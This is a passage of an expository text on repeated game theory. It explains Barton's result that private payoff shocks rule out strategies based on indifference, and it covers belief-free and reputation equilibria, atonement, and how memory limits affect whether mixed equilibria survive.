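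Given this assumption, almost every type of agent takes the same action in every state, whatever consequences the designer chooses. In repeated games, the result still holds when only the payoffs from current actions vary privately and everyone knows how players value the future.

The public goods game shows why the theorem is true. Fix any response by the other player, proportional or not. A contribution of *a* then gives a player

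κ*a* + *r*(*a*),

where *r*(*a*) covers everything that does not depend on today's κ, namely the cost of contributing and the effect on later periods. Plotted against κ, each contribution is a straight line with slope *a*. The player chooses whichever line is highest at her κ, so her best payoff follows the upper edge of all these lines, which is a convex curve.

If two contributions tie for best, their lines cross on this edge and the curve has a kink. The slope of the curve never falls as κ rises, and it stays between 0 and 1. So the best contribution can jump by 0.1 or more at no more than ten kinks, by 0.01 or more at no more than a hundred, and so on. The values of κ that produce a tie can therefore be listed, and a draw from a density has zero probability of landing on any of them. Under proportional response, the only tie is at κ = 0.6, where all contributions tie and the slope of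 the curve jumps from 0 to 1.

With several actions and several private payoffs, the curve becomes a convex surface. Barton uses the standard theorem that a convex function on a finite-dimensional space is differentiable almost everywhere. Where the surface is differentiable, its slopes determine a single best choice. The state does not enter this calculation, so the best choice is the same in every state.

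### Which equilibria the principle rules out

The consequences for repeated games depend on what players can observe. Barton first considers games in which players see a public signal as well as private signals that are conditionally independent and too noisy to prove what another player did. In any equilibrium without private randomisation, which for Barton includes basing an action on private preferences, players must ignore their private signals and use only public information, so the equilibrium is a perfect public equilibrium.

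The reasoning is the same as for the lychee trader who was certain that her partner had sent good mangoes. The noise assumption matters because a signal that could occur only after a deviation would change the player's beliefs. If Stigler's firms have independent sales figures and no informative public signal, pure strategies therefore cannot support any collusion.

Perfect public equilibria must meet a further condition even when players see each other's actions perfectly, which is that a player can use a piece of information only if it also matters for what the others do. Proportional response fails this condition even if both contributions are visible. Player 1 reacts to player 2's last contribution, but player 2 does not react to it. That contribution therefore makes no difference to the situation player 1 faces, and her private preferences decide what she does. The entrants in the chain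 store game had the same problem, since they reacted to the store's last action and the store did not. A trigger strategy meets the condition because both players react to the same defection.

Players who rely only on public information cannot act on private evidence that somebody cheated. A cheater must also respond to a bad public signal just as an innocent player would, so the cheater cannot make amends while the others carry on as before.

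Barton shows that if all monitoring is private, noisy and conditionally independent, any combination of actions that players choose with certainty in some period must be an equilibrium of the stage game, even if they randomise later. Bhaskar and Obara had found that trigger strategies could not start with certain cooperation when signals were independent. Belief-free strategies seemed to avoid this limit, because an indifferent player can cooperate with certainty at first and still respond to the first signal. With private preferences, however, no strategy can start with certain cooperation under independent signals.

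With private preferences, players in a belief-free equilibrium must play an equilibrium of the stage game in every period in which the belief-free property holds, so in the prisoners' dilemma they defect. In the versions with review phases, beliefs are irrelevant only when a new phase begins, so the result applies directly only to the first period of each phase. Kandori and Obara's two-state strategies are open to the same objection, since a player's own state gives her no reason to prefer one action to another.

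Barton states no monitoring assumption for this result, but its scope depends on the definition of "belief-free". Barton's definition requires a player's strategy to be optimal against every history the others might have, including histories that conflict with her own. Ely and colleagues also count equilibria as belief-free when players use only a shared public signal, because private histories then play no role. The argument does not rule out these equilibria, because a shared signal reveals what the others are about to do, which gives a player a reason to react.

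### From an assumption to a theorem

Hitoshi Matsushima used this principle before it was proved. *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991) calls it "independence of irrelevant information" and uses it to decide which equilibria are reasonable. It requires players to act the same way whenever their beliefs are the same, and it is one of the three conditions behind Matsushima's result. Matsushima assumed it as a restriction on behaviour rather than deriving it from private preferences, so a theorist who thought that indifferent players might react to irrelevant signals could reject it.

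Michihiro Kandori's unpublished paper of the same year did not impose the restriction. According to Bhaskar and van Damme, the signals in Kandori's two-period example are independent, and the stage game has only one equilibrium, a mixed one. Unlike the traders, the players therefore have no good and bad outcomes to switch between. They rely on the fact that a mixed equilibrium fixes only how often a player takes each action overall, so the player can still decide when to take it.

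This can deter cheating, as in the following example, whose numbers are not Kandori's. Suppose that in the second period each player can be soft or tough, that both actions earn less against a tough opponent, and that a player is indifferent between them when the opponent is tough with probability 0.2. In the first period, honest behaviour produces a bad signal 10% of the time and cheating 90% of the time. Let each player be tough after every bad signal and after one in nine good signals. An honest player then faces a tough opponent with probability 0.1 + 0.9/9, or 0.2, and is willing to follow the plan. A cheat faces one with probability 0.9 + 0.1/9, or about 0.91.

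With private payoff shocks, a player is tough when the current shock favours toughness, whatever the signal was, so toughness no longer depends on history. Players are still tough about 20% of the time because the mixed equilibrium of the stage game survives, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. But a cheat now faces a tough opponent no more often than an honest player does, so nothing deters cheating.

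V. Bhaskar generalized this criticism in an unpublished 1996 paper whose subtitle called such strategies a "counter-example" to Harsanyi's theorem. Bhaskar and van Damme report that the criticism applies to any equilibrium in which an indifferent player chooses differently after different histories. They add that Kandori's example also fails if the signals are at all correlated. A player's signal would then help predict whether the opponent was about to be tough, so the player would no longer be exactly indifferent.

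Barton's theorem connects Matsushima's restriction with Bhaskar's criticism. Players ignore irrelevant signals because they almost always have a strict preference, so the restriction follows from ordinary optimising behaviour. The theorem also covers communication. For example, a contractor who earns the same from every recommendation is willing to recommend the service that suits the customer best. But if the contractor has even slight private preferences between the services, the recommendation will follow those preferences and reveal nothing about the customer's needs. In 2021, Diehl and Kuzmics had already made this point about one model of cheap talk, in which messages do not directly affect payoffs.

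### What could still make a player respond

Barton allows that some strategies may approximate a belief-free equilibrium when preferences are private. These strategies would have to involve private randomisation, and they would not be belief-free themselves, because players would care what the others believed.

In the prisoners' dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, suppose the shock to defecting is equally likely to take any value between −0.01 and 0.01. To cooperate for certain after a good signal, a player must value cooperating at least 0.01 more than defecting before the shock. To defect 87% of the time after a bad signal, she must value cooperating about 0.007 less than defecting. In the original equilibrium, the two actions are worth the same after both signals, so the opponent's behaviour would have to vary slightly with something that her signal helps her predict. The required differences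 shrink with the shocks, so strategies that meet these conditions could in principle approach the original ones.

Strategies that depend only on the latest signal cannot produce these differences if the signals are independent. A player's signal about her opponent does not help her predict his next action, because that action depends on his signal about her. Both players would therefore ignore their signals and defect forever. A successful approximation would need players to remember more, such as their own past actions. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris have studied how much memory matters.

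Players can also have a real reason to react to what they have seen. Barton identifies two such reasons, one involving payoffs and the other beliefs.

The signal may affect the player's own payoffs. Someone who resents being let down may get less enjoyment from contributing after a bad signal. Suppose that κ is equally likely to take any value between 0.59 and 0.61, and that the other player's response is fixed. If resentment lowers the value of contributing a unit by 0.02, everyone withholds after a bad signal. If it lowers the value by only 0.001, the share of players who contribute drops from 50% to 45%. Players react strongly only if the resentment is large compared with the private variation in tastes.

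Even then, a particular equilibrium of the original game may not survive. Barton notes that equilibria with slightly altered preferences generally approximate some equilibrium based on indifference, but which ones survive depends on the alteration. In one class of cheap-talk games, making the sender slightly sympathetic to the receiver left only equilibria in which the messages carried no information.

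The information may instead change what the player expects from the others, either because their signals are correlated with hers or because they have randomised. In the public goods game, a signal affects her choice only if it predicts how the other player will react to her contribution, because the amount he gives today does not change her gain from withholding. If a low signal makes her think there is a 10% chance that he has stopped responding, she expects withholding to reduce her payoff tomorrow by 0.36 instead of 0.4. She then contributes only if her κ is above 0.64, so nobody with a κ between 0.59 and 0.61 contributes. Even a 1% suspicion lowers the share who contribute from 50% to 30%.

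Under proportional response, a low signal gives her no reason to suspect this, because a player who gave little last time responds the same way as one who gave a lot.

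## Randomising in every period: reputation as a choice between present payoff and future trust

The fruit traders and the players in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma randomise only once, at the start. Bhaskar and van Damme also construct an equilibrium in which a seller randomises in every period between taking a quick profit and keeping a customer's trust.

### A seller and a regular customer

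In each period, a customer decides whether to buy and a seller simultaneously decides whether to supply high or low quality. The price is always 4. High quality costs the seller 2 and is worth 10 to the customer, while low quality costs her 1 and is worth nothing to him. High-quality goods spoil 5% of the time and then arrive as low quality. The table gives the customer's average payoff first.

| | Seller supplies high quality | Seller supplies low quality |
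|---|---|---|
| **Customer buys** | 5.5, 2 | −4, 3 |
| **Customer does not buy** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The seller and the customer both know whether the customer bought, but only the customer sees what arrived. In a single period, the customer gains by buying if the probability of high quality is above 0.42.

If the seller were certain to supply high quality, the customer would ignore bad deliveries, as the traders did. In the equilibrium, she therefore supplies high quality with probability 0.8 in each period until she first supplies low quality, which she then does in every later period. The customer buys until his first bad delivery and then stops.

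To randomise, the seller has to be indifferent between high and low quality. Low quality earns her an extra 1 today but loses the customer. High quality keeps him with probability 0.95, and she can then cheat him next period for a profit of 3. At a discount factor of 0.9, that prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 3, or about 2.6, so she would never cheat today. The players restore indifference with the same restarts that helped patient players in the prisoners' dilemma. After each period, a public random event continues the current round with probability 0.39 and otherwise starts a new one in which past play is ignored. This reduces the value of cheating him next period to 0.39 × 2.6, or almost exactly 1, which equals the gain from cheating today.

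The restarts matter more here than in the prisoners' dilemma, where each player's opening odds kept the other indifferent. This customer never randomises, so only the continuation probability can balance the seller's incentives, and it has to take one exact value. Splitting the game into several interleaved ones would not produce that value, because the number of games must be whole. Without public randomisation, Bhaskar and van Damme could neither construct an equilibrium with any cooperation nor rule one out.

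Low quality never arrives as high, so after a good delivery the customer knows that the seller has not cheated yet and expects high quality with probability 0.8. After a bad delivery, either high-quality goods spoiled, which had probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or she supplied low quality, which had probability 0.2. The probability that she has not cheated is therefore 0.04/0.24, or one sixth. If she has not, she supplies high quality with probability 0.8, so the overall probability of high quality next time is about 0.13. Buying again would leave the customer about 2.5 worse off, even allowing for the chance that a good delivery would restore his trust.

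When the seller randomises in every period, a bad delivery damages the seller's reputation as much in the fiftieth period of a round as in the first. In the equilibrium with one opening draw, a late bad signal cut a player's belief only to 0.485, because a long good record had ruled out the possibility that the opponent had defected from the start. Here the seller may cheat for the first time in any period, so even after a long good record, cheating remains a plausible explanation for a bad delivery.

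Other odds also work, up to about a 0.92 probability of high quality. Above that, the customer would forgive a bad delivery. If only 1% of the goods spoiled, the limit would be about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as spoilage disappears. The seller averages 1.95 per period at any of these odds, close to the 2 she would earn by always supplying high quality to a customer who always bought. Her cheating mainly hurts the customer, who averages 3.2 when she supplies high quality with probability 0.8 and 4.4 at 0.92, compared with 5.5 if she never cheated.

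### What cost shocks do to the customer's threat

Suppose the seller's saving from low quality varies from sale to sale by a private shock, equally likely to take any value between −0.05 and 0.05. While the customer trusts her, she cheats only when the saving exceeds a threshold. If the continuation probability stayed at its original value of 0.390, she would supply high quality only 55% of the time, however small the shocks. Raising it to 0.397 makes the future valuable enough to bring her back to 80%. Smaller shocks require a smaller adjustment, so this part of the equilibrium survives.

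The difficulty arises after the seller has cheated. She then expects no sale, so high and low quality both earn her nothing, yet the customer stays away only because he expects her to choose low quality.

If the shocks affect the cost of preparing the goods, whether or not anyone buys them, they break this tie. A seller who has cheated then chooses high quality half the time. After a bad delivery, the customer should expect high quality with probability

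1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.5 = 0.55,

which is well above 0.42. Buying once more would earn him about 1.2, even if he never bought again. He therefore ignores the bad delivery, the seller has no reason to supply high quality, and the equilibrium collapses. A distribution of shocks that nearly always favoured low quality would avoid this, so the equilibrium cannot pass the strong version of the test, which covers every distribution.

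If the shocks apply only to goods that she sells, the tie remains, and she can still choose low quality after cheating. But the equilibrium then requires her to be certain that there will be no sale. Suppose one low-quality delivery in a hundred passes for high quality. A seller who has cheated now knows there is a 1% chance that the customer will come back. Quality matters to her only if he does, and in that case she faces the same choice as a seller who has never cheated, between a slightly higher profit today and his future custom. The same shocks lead her to the same decision, so she too supplies high quality 80% of the time. The customer then learns nothing from a bad delivery about the quality of the next one, so he has no reason to stop buying.

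Cheating changes how likely the seller thinks a sale is, but not which quality she prefers if a sale occurs. By the private sunspot principle, her choice of quality should therefore not depend on whether she has cheated. A trader who had cheated, by contrast, had a strict reason to stay out.

The game could be changed slightly so that high quality costs the seller an extra 0.2 to prepare even when nobody buys, as it might for a baker who has to bake before the shop opens. A seller who expected no customer would then strictly prefer low quality, and shocks smaller than 0.2 would not change that.

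### Other ways to make the threat credible

Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, study a similar problem between an employer and a worker. Only the employer sees whether the worker's output is good, and she can then pay a bonus. She would rather keep the money, so in earlier theories the relationship ends with some probability whenever she does not pay, which makes her indifferent between paying and not paying. But if she has slightly persistent private information about future revenue, she pays when the relationship looks valuable and refuses when it does not, whatever the worker produced, so the worker has no reason to make an effort.

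Bhaskar and colleagues restore some effort by combining random shirking with simultaneous reports. The worker shirks with a small probability in every period. At the end of the period, he reports whether he worked, while the employer reports whether output was good. If the reports conflict, the relationship is more likely to end. Because the worker sometimes shirks, observing output helps the employer predict his report. For example, if he shirks 5% of the time, and output is good 90% of the time when he works and 10% of the time when he shirks, the probability that he shirked is 32% after bad output but only 0.6% after good output.

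Even when output is bad, the worker has usually worked, so the employer would always report good output if every conflict between her report and his carried the same penalty. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman's working paper (2022) gives a rule for setting the penalties. In this example, a report of good output that conflicts with an admission of shirking carries almost seven times the penalty of a report of bad output that conflicts with a claim of effort. The employer and the worker then both strictly prefer to tell the truth. The worker shirks with the same probability whatever has happened before, so small shocks to his cost of effort can replace the randomising.

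The prisoners' dilemma did not require such reports. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the employer's bonus, which is public and comes after the worker's choice, whereas players in the prisoners' dilemma move simultaneously and never see each other's actions. The reports must also be simultaneous, because effort would collapse again if the employer or the worker could hear the other's report first.

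In other markets, a past cheat may strictly prefer to cheat again. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, describe lenders who meet each borrower only once and see the borrower's record for a limited time. A borrower who has just defaulted will be shut out of credit for a long time anyway, so she loses little by defaulting again. A borrower whose default is about to disappear from the record would repay. If lenders can tell the two apart, they lend to the second, which shortens the punishment for default and eventually makes all lending impossible. But if lenders learn only whether a borrower has defaulted within that time, they may refuse everyone who has, because enough of these borrowers would default again. Both sides can then have strict incentives, and Bhaskar and Thomas prove that equilibria with strict incentives after every history survive small payoff shocks.

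Sellers who can delete bad reviews undermine this kind of exclusion. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that in a game where buyers want to buy more when quality is good, such sellers never supply good products in any equilibrium that survives private payoff shocks. A seller with the best possible record has nothing more to gain from good reviews, so she always supplies bad products. Any buyer willing to buy from her would be at least as willing to buy from anyone else, so a good record gives a seller no advantage. Cooperation can survive if players find it more attractive to cooperate with someone who defects than with someone who cooperates. Established players then stop cooperating, but newcomers cooperate with them to become established themselves.

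### Barton's definition

In *(Ab)using Indifference*, Barton defines a belief-based equilibrium by what players do whenever they are not certain to choose their short-run best action:

- They randomise, or let their choice depend on private preferences.
- Their action affects their own future strategy.

If players choose amounts, such as contributions to a public good, the definition also requires that they never choose an amount strictly inside a range of equally good ones. Small changes in preferences would push them to one end of the range. This requirement excludes the proportional response strategy in the public goods game, which often calls for a partial contribution.

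Read literally, the definition requires players to randomise in every period in which they might cooperate. Barton cites Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium as an example, but it does not meet this requirement, because players who draw the trigger strategy cooperate with certainty until a bad signal arrives.

An equilibrium can meet the definition without surviving private preferences. The seller in Bhaskar and van Damme's model randomises, and her choice affects what she does later, so she satisfies both conditions. But she has no strict reason to behave differently after cheating.

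Barton points out that, when everyone's preferences are known, any belief-based equilibrium is also belief-free if players have only two actions and randomise after every history. Such players are always indifferent between their two actions, so every strategy is optimal for them.

Private preferences can separate the two kinds of equilibrium. After one history, a player may weigh a large gain today against a large loss later, and after another, a small gain against a small loss. When preferences are known, the gain and the loss balance exactly in both cases. Once private shocks affect the value of today's payoff, the player may treat the two cases differently. Barton makes this point in a footnote but does not work out an example.

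### Atonement

Barton's own example of a belief-based equilibrium starts from a strategy called atonement. In the public goods game, a player who has contributed too little contributes fully in the next period, while the others hold back. Everyone then returns to full contributions.

Suppose two players each get 0.6 from every unit either of them contributes, and the discount factor is 0.9. Normally each contributes 1 and earns 0.2. If player 1 contributes only 0.4, she earns 0.24 more that period. In the next period she contributes 1, but player 2 holds back 0.741 for each unit she withheld and so contributes 0.556. Player 1 then earns −0.067 instead of 0.2, a discounted loss of 0.24, which cancels her gain. Player 2 earns 0.378 in that second period.

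The guilty player accepts a payoff below the 0 she could guarantee herself by contributing nothing, because this restores cooperation in a single period. Her partner would not agree to skip the punishment, since he earns more during it than in normal times. If both players held back to 0.556, each would earn only 0.111, and both would prefer to skip the punishment.

With more than two players who see only the total contribution, atonement depends on private information. Suppose three players should each contribute 1 and the total is 2.4. Each innocent player knows that somebody fell short but not who. Only the guilty player knows that she should now contribute fully. Each of the others holds back 0.370 per missing unit and, since 0.6 is missing, contributes 0.778.

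Atonement is impossible in a perfect public equilibrium, because players' strategies depend only on what everyone has seen. After a total of 2.4, a player who cheated has to behave as an innocent player would, so her future payoff is the same as if she had been innocent, whereas under atonement it is lower.

This restriction can be costly. If everyone, including the guilty player, reacts to the total in proportion to the shortfall, contributions close to 1 require a discount factor above

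(1 − κ)/κ × *N*/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of players and κ is the value of a unit to each of them. With three players and κ = 0.6, the discount factor would have to be above 1, which is impossible. Atonement needs only (1 − κ)/κ, or 0.667.

Barton also shows that if players see only an anonymous public signal, such as the total, no symmetric perfect public equilibrium can sustain cooperation once players can renegotiate. Any punishment hurts all players alike, so they would all agree to cancel it. Atonement solves this problem completely only with two players. In the three-player example, the punishment also lowers the innocent players' payoffs slightly, from 0.8 to 0.756, because each loses when the other holds back.

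### Spending a reputation and keeping it

Private preferences also disrupt the atonement strategy, because a player whose κ is even slightly below 0.6 would contribute nothing. Some players will therefore cheat in every period, and the strategy has to allow for them.

In Barton's version, each player contributes nothing with probability ρ in every period and otherwise follows the atonement rule. Since an innocent player might have contributed nothing anyway, the planned reduction after a bad signal has to be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). With two players and ρ = 0.1, the reduction rises from 0.741 to 0.823. If one player contributes nothing, the other should contribute only 0.177 next time.

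As in Harsanyi's account, private differences can take the place of randomising. Each player's κ varies from period to period with their need for cash. Players whose κ is below a threshold κ* contribute nothing, and ρ is the probability that a player's κ is below κ*. For example, if κ is equally likely to take any value between 0.7 and 0.9, and ρ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.72.

A player with a κ of 0.71 needs cash badly enough to cheat and accept the damage to her reputation. The others will hold back next time, and she will have to contribute fully to regain their trust. A player with a κ of 0.8 finds it less of a burden to contribute, so she does, either to keep her good name or to restore it if she cheated last time. Their positions may be reversed in the next period. Their reputations therefore reflect only what each has just done and will do next, and nothing lasting about their characters.

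### Why noise may bring leniency

The random cheating strategy assumes that everyone sees the total contribution exactly. Barton describes how it should change with noisy signals, but calls this analysis informal. Barton calls a full analysis of a belief-based equilibrium with both noisy monitoring and private preferences "beyond the scope" of the paper, so the existence of such an equilibrium in this game remains unproved.

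Suppose an innocent player receives a bad signal about her partner. If he contributed nothing, he expects her to hold back, so she gains no goodwill by contributing more than the reduced amount. If the signal is false, he expects a full contribution, and holding back will damage her reputation. A player close to the threshold κ* holds back if there is any chance that her partner cheated. A player with a high κ loses little by contributing, so she gives the full amount to be safe unless she has good reason to believe the signal. If too many players do this, cheats go unpunished.

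A simplified calculation shows how confident she must be. A player at the threshold is indifferent between contributing and withholding when others expect a contribution, so the reputation she earns per unit must be worth 1 − κ*, the net cost of a unit to her. An innocent player with a higher κ, who believes with probability *p* that her partner cheated, can expect only (1 − *p*)(1 − κ*) from contributing an extra unit. It costs her 1 − κ. She therefore holds back if

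*p* ≥ (κ − κ*)/(1 − κ*).

Suppose signals are wrong with a fixed probability. The table gives the lowest probability of cheating at which even the player with the highest κ believes a bad signal enough to act on it. In both columns, κ is uniformly distributed over the range, with mean 0.8.

| Probability of a wrong signal | κ between 0.75 and 0.85 | κ between 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
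| 10% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 26.8% |

Noisier signals require more cheating, because otherwise most bad signals would be false alarms. More varied preferences also require more cheating, because the players with the highest κ are then further from the threshold and need stronger evidence before they hold back.

Barton's prediction about leniency follows from the threshold κ*. More cheating requires a higher κ*, so players who gain less from withholding must also be willing to cheat, and they will be willing only if they lose less by cheating. In the wider range of preferences, the threshold rises from 0.708 to 0.754 as errors increase from 2% to 20%, so the expected cost of withholding a unit has to fall from 0.292 to 0.246.

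As monitoring becomes very accurate, by contrast, hardly anyone has to cheat, and the threshold approaches the lowest possible κ. The punishment must then deter almost everyone, including players who badly need cash, so contributions during the punishment may fall close to zero. A typical player would find cheating very unattractive and would see the equilibrium as much like an ordinary one with perfect monitoring, in which others occasionally make mistakes.

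In belief-free equilibria, by contrast, less reliable signals require a stronger reaction, because the threat must exactly cancel a fixed gain from cheating. In the belief-free equilibrium of the prisoners' dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, the probability of defecting after a bad signal rises from 0.58 when 2% of signals are wrong to 0.93 when 20% are.

Barton's argument shows that a player should expect to lose less by cheating when monitoring is noisier, but the others may still have to react more strongly to each bad signal, because noisier signals detect cheating less reliably. With 2% errors, cheating raises the chance of a bad signal by 96 percentage points, but with 20% errors, by only 60. To keep the expected loss from cheating the same, the reaction to each bad signal would have to be 1.6 times as strong. In the example, the expected loss falls by only about 16%, so the reaction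 would still have to be at least a third stronger. Reactions become milder only if the threshold rises fast enough to outweigh this effect, which requires preferences to vary more widely than they do in the example.

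## How memory and the richness of signals limit survival

Barton's theorem leaves open whether players with private preferences could come close to a belief-free equilibrium by using slightly different strategies. Bhaskar and colleagues had studied this question for the prisoners' dilemma in 2008 and found that the answer depends on how much of the past the players remember. They assumed that the players see each other's actions perfectly and receive new, independent payoff shocks in every period. Since the players don't have to infer each other's actions, any failure comes from indifference rather than noisy signals.

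### One period of memory

The strategies they tested come from Ely and Välimäki. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya and Takahashi, 2010) gives a simple version in which a player cooperates with probability *p* if the opponent cooperated last time and with a lower probability *q* if the opponent defected. As in Olszewski's example, the reaction has to cancel the gain from defecting exactly. With *g* = *l* = 1, this requires *p* − *q* = 1/(2δ), which is 0.556 at a discount factor of 0.9. For example, the players might use *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.244.

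Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, for almost all distributions of the shocks, no such equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which players remember only one period. The difficulty is that when both players remember only one period, tomorrow's play depends only on today's two actions, so the past can affect player 1's incentives today only through the probability that player 2 is about to cooperate. If that probability is the same after two different histories, player 1 has the same threshold for her shock after both and cooperates with the same probability.

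Suppose player 1 cooperated yesterday. Player 2 will then cooperate today with probability 0.8, whatever he did yesterday himself, so player 1 has no reason to base her choice on what he did. Yet the strategy above requires her to cooperate with probability 0.8 if he cooperated yesterday and 0.244 if he defected.

Small differences in player 2's odds cannot explain why player 1's odds of cooperating move from 0.8 to 0.244, even though small shocks make players responsive to small incentives. If such small differences were enough, the large change in his odds after she defects would overwhelm the shocks, and she would always or never cooperate instead of randomising.

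### When both players react to the same event

The difficulty is milder if both players have the same odds of cooperating after every history, a property that Bhaskar and colleagues called strong symmetry in a 2004 version of their paper. At a discount factor of 0.9, both players could cooperate with probability *c* after mutual cooperation, *c* − 0.370 after a single defection and *c* − 0.741 after mutual defection. An opponent's cooperation is then worth 3, with 2 received at once and 1 later, because a player who cooperates today is more likely to cooperate tomorrow. By cooperating, a player raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by 0.370. This is worth 0.9 × 0.370 × 3, or 1, which equals the payoff the player gives up by cooperating. Without shocks, any *c* between 0.741 and 1 gives an equilibrium.

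With shocks, a player's incentive to cooperate changes in a straight line with the opponent's probability of cooperating. The three probabilities are equally spaced, so the three thresholds for the shock must be equally spaced as well. Whether they are depends on the distribution:

- If the shocks are uniform, equal steps in probability always correspond to equal steps in the threshold, so every *c* strictly between 0.741 and 1 survives.
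- If they are bell-shaped, only the equilibrium with a middle probability of one half survives. Its probabilities are 0.870, 0.5 and 0.130.
- If larger shocks are always more likely than smaller ones up to some maximum, none of these equilibria survives.

Each equilibrium in this family therefore fails for almost every distribution, although another in the family may survive. Barton distinguishes this sensitivity from the outright disappearance that follows from the private sunspot principle, and compares both to systems of linear equations. A system with as many equations as unknowns can have a continuum of solutions if some of the equations are redundant. A small change in the coefficients then typically leaves one solution, which depends on the change. If a system has more equations than unknowns, a small change typically leaves no solution.

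The private sunspot principle also explains why symmetry helps. In the asymmetric strategy, player 1 reacts to player 2's last action but player 2 does not, so that action is irrelevant to player 1. Under strong symmetry, both players react to the same event, and each has a reason to react because the other does.

The 2004 version claimed that players with any finite memory could approximate the Ely–Välimäki equilibria if and only if those equilibria were strongly symmetric. The published result covers only one period of memory. In 2012, Bhaskar and colleagues described the purification of belief-free strategies with finite memory as an open question.

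### What unlimited memory adds

The 2008 article also shows that if players in the game with shocks can remember everything, they can approximate any completely mixed equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, both actions have positive probability after every history.

The asymmetric strategy with cooperation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.244 shows how this is possible. Suppose the shock to defecting is uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05. Player 1 then cooperates 80% of the time if cooperating is worth 0.03 more than defecting before the shock, and 24.4% of the time if it is worth about 0.026 less. Player 2 can create this difference by varying how much her cooperation raises his chance of cooperating tomorrow. The increase should be about 0.572 instead of 0.556 when her probability of cooperating is high, and about 0.541 when it is low.

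To do this, player 2 has to keep track of player 1's odds. Those odds depend on what player 2 did yesterday, so his behaviour tomorrow must depend slightly on his own action yesterday. This changes his odds tomorrow, which requires player 1 to adjust again the day after, and so on without end. The adjustments don't build up, because each one has to offset only the latest shock. Complete mixing makes them possible by leaving room to move every probability up or down.

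Player 2's last action now affects how he will react to player 1's action, so she has a real reason to respond to it. His last action is no longer a private sunspot, and the players' strategies are no longer belief-free, as Barton notes of any such approximation.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, give a similar construction for the chain store. In the original equilibrium with *c* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, entrants stay out after a fight and enter with probability 0.625 after an accommodation. With shocks, they must also count how many times in a row the store has accommodated. If the shocks to staying out and to fighting are uniform between 0 and 0.1, entrants enter with probability 0.61340 after one accommodation, 0.61142 after two and 0.61143 after three. The differences shrink about 300-fold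 at each step but never reach zero.

The equilibrium depends on entrants distinguishing a fifth accommodation from a sixth, even when the effect on the odds is far too small to measure. No real entrant would do this, so the equilibrium is hard to believe as a description of behaviour.

### When the past drops out of sight

If memory is limited and only one player moves at a time, reputation-based mixed equilibria do not survive private payoff shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Suppose one player's choice depends on an irrelevant event more than *K* periods old. With payoff shocks, the player will do this only if somebody else will later respond to the same event, which by then will be more than *K* + 1 periods old. That player needs the same kind of reason, and so on. So either nobody responds to irrelevant events, or at least two players have unlimited memories.

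V. Bhaskar first used this argument in 1998 for a model of gifts between generations. Pei (2023) sets out the model step by step in *Lecture 14*. In each period, one person is born with a fixed endowment, can give some of it to the person born just before, and hopes to receive a gift from the person born next. If everyone sees the whole past, a trigger strategy in which people give as long as all their predecessors gave supports the efficient gift.

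Suppose that every gift can eventually no longer be observed. The last person who can see whether a particular ancestor gave is followed by someone who cannot see it and so will not respond to it. This last observer's payoff from giving is therefore the same whatever the ancestor did. With a payoff shock, the last observer almost always has a strict preference, and so ignores the ancestor's behaviour. The observer before then has no reason to respond to it either. Working backwards, not even the ancestor's immediate successor responds, so nobody gives anything. Without shocks, a mixed equilibrium can support the efficient gift even if people see only their immediate predecessor's choice, but this equilibrium disappears when there are small shocks.

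Less precise information can prevent the unravelling. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a version in which each person either gives or doesn't, and sees only how many of the last two people gave. Everyone gives if both did and otherwise keeps the endowment. A person who sees that only one gave cannot tell which one. If the more recent person failed to give, the next person will see at most one gift and keep the endowment anyway, so giving now would be pointless. Somebody who thinks this likely enough strictly prefers not to give. One failure therefore ends the gifts for good, although nobody sees further back than two people. All the incentives are strict, so the equilibrium survives small shocks. The coarse credit records in Bhaskar and Thomas's (2019) model protect lending in a similar way.

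Simultaneous moves can also stop the unravelling. In another variant of the chain store game, the store must choose whether to fight before it knows whether anyone will enter, and choosing to fight costs it *z* even if nobody does. The entrant stays out and the store chooses to fight as long as both did so in the previous period. After any other outcome, the entrant comes in and the store accommodates. If *z* = 1, the store strictly prefers to keep choosing to fight whenever its discount factor is above one half. Both players look back only one period, but they respond to the same outcome at the same time.

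### Newcomers and established players

In a large community where people meet a new partner each time, they rely on the partner's record instead of memory. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs for players who can erase parts of their records, "seniors" have cooperated at least once and "juniors" never have. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, but only sometimes with each other. Players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting only when two juniors meet.

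For example, suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 against a defector and by 1 against a cooperator (*l* = 0.2 and *g* = 1). Each player leaves the community with probability 0.3 after every period and discounts the future by a further factor of 0.95. In Pei's equilibrium, about 36% of the players are then juniors, and becoming a senior is worth about 0.5 to a junior. Juniors lose only 0.2 by cooperating with a senior, so they strictly prefer to do so. The loss from cooperating with another junior rises with the probability that the other junior cooperates, and it reaches 0.5 when that probability is about 0.37. Juniors therefore cooperate with each other about 37% of the time.

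This randomising is harmless because it doesn't depend on history. Two juniors who meet are in much the same position as Row and Column in the single-period game, and private shocks can replace their randomising in the same way. If the value of becoming a senior stays the same, shocks of up to 0.01 raise the probability of cooperation only from 0.374 to 0.377.

Cooperation requires a steady supply of juniors, since seniors gain only from meeting them. If players in this example stayed for more than about 170 periods on average, juniors would be so rare that becoming a senior would no longer be worth 0.2. Pei proves more generally that players who live long enough almost never cooperate, however patient they are. In earlier models, where players cannot erase their records, cooperation tends to require the reverse of this example's payoffs, so that players give up less by cooperating against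 cooperators than against defectors.

### Signals that shade into one another

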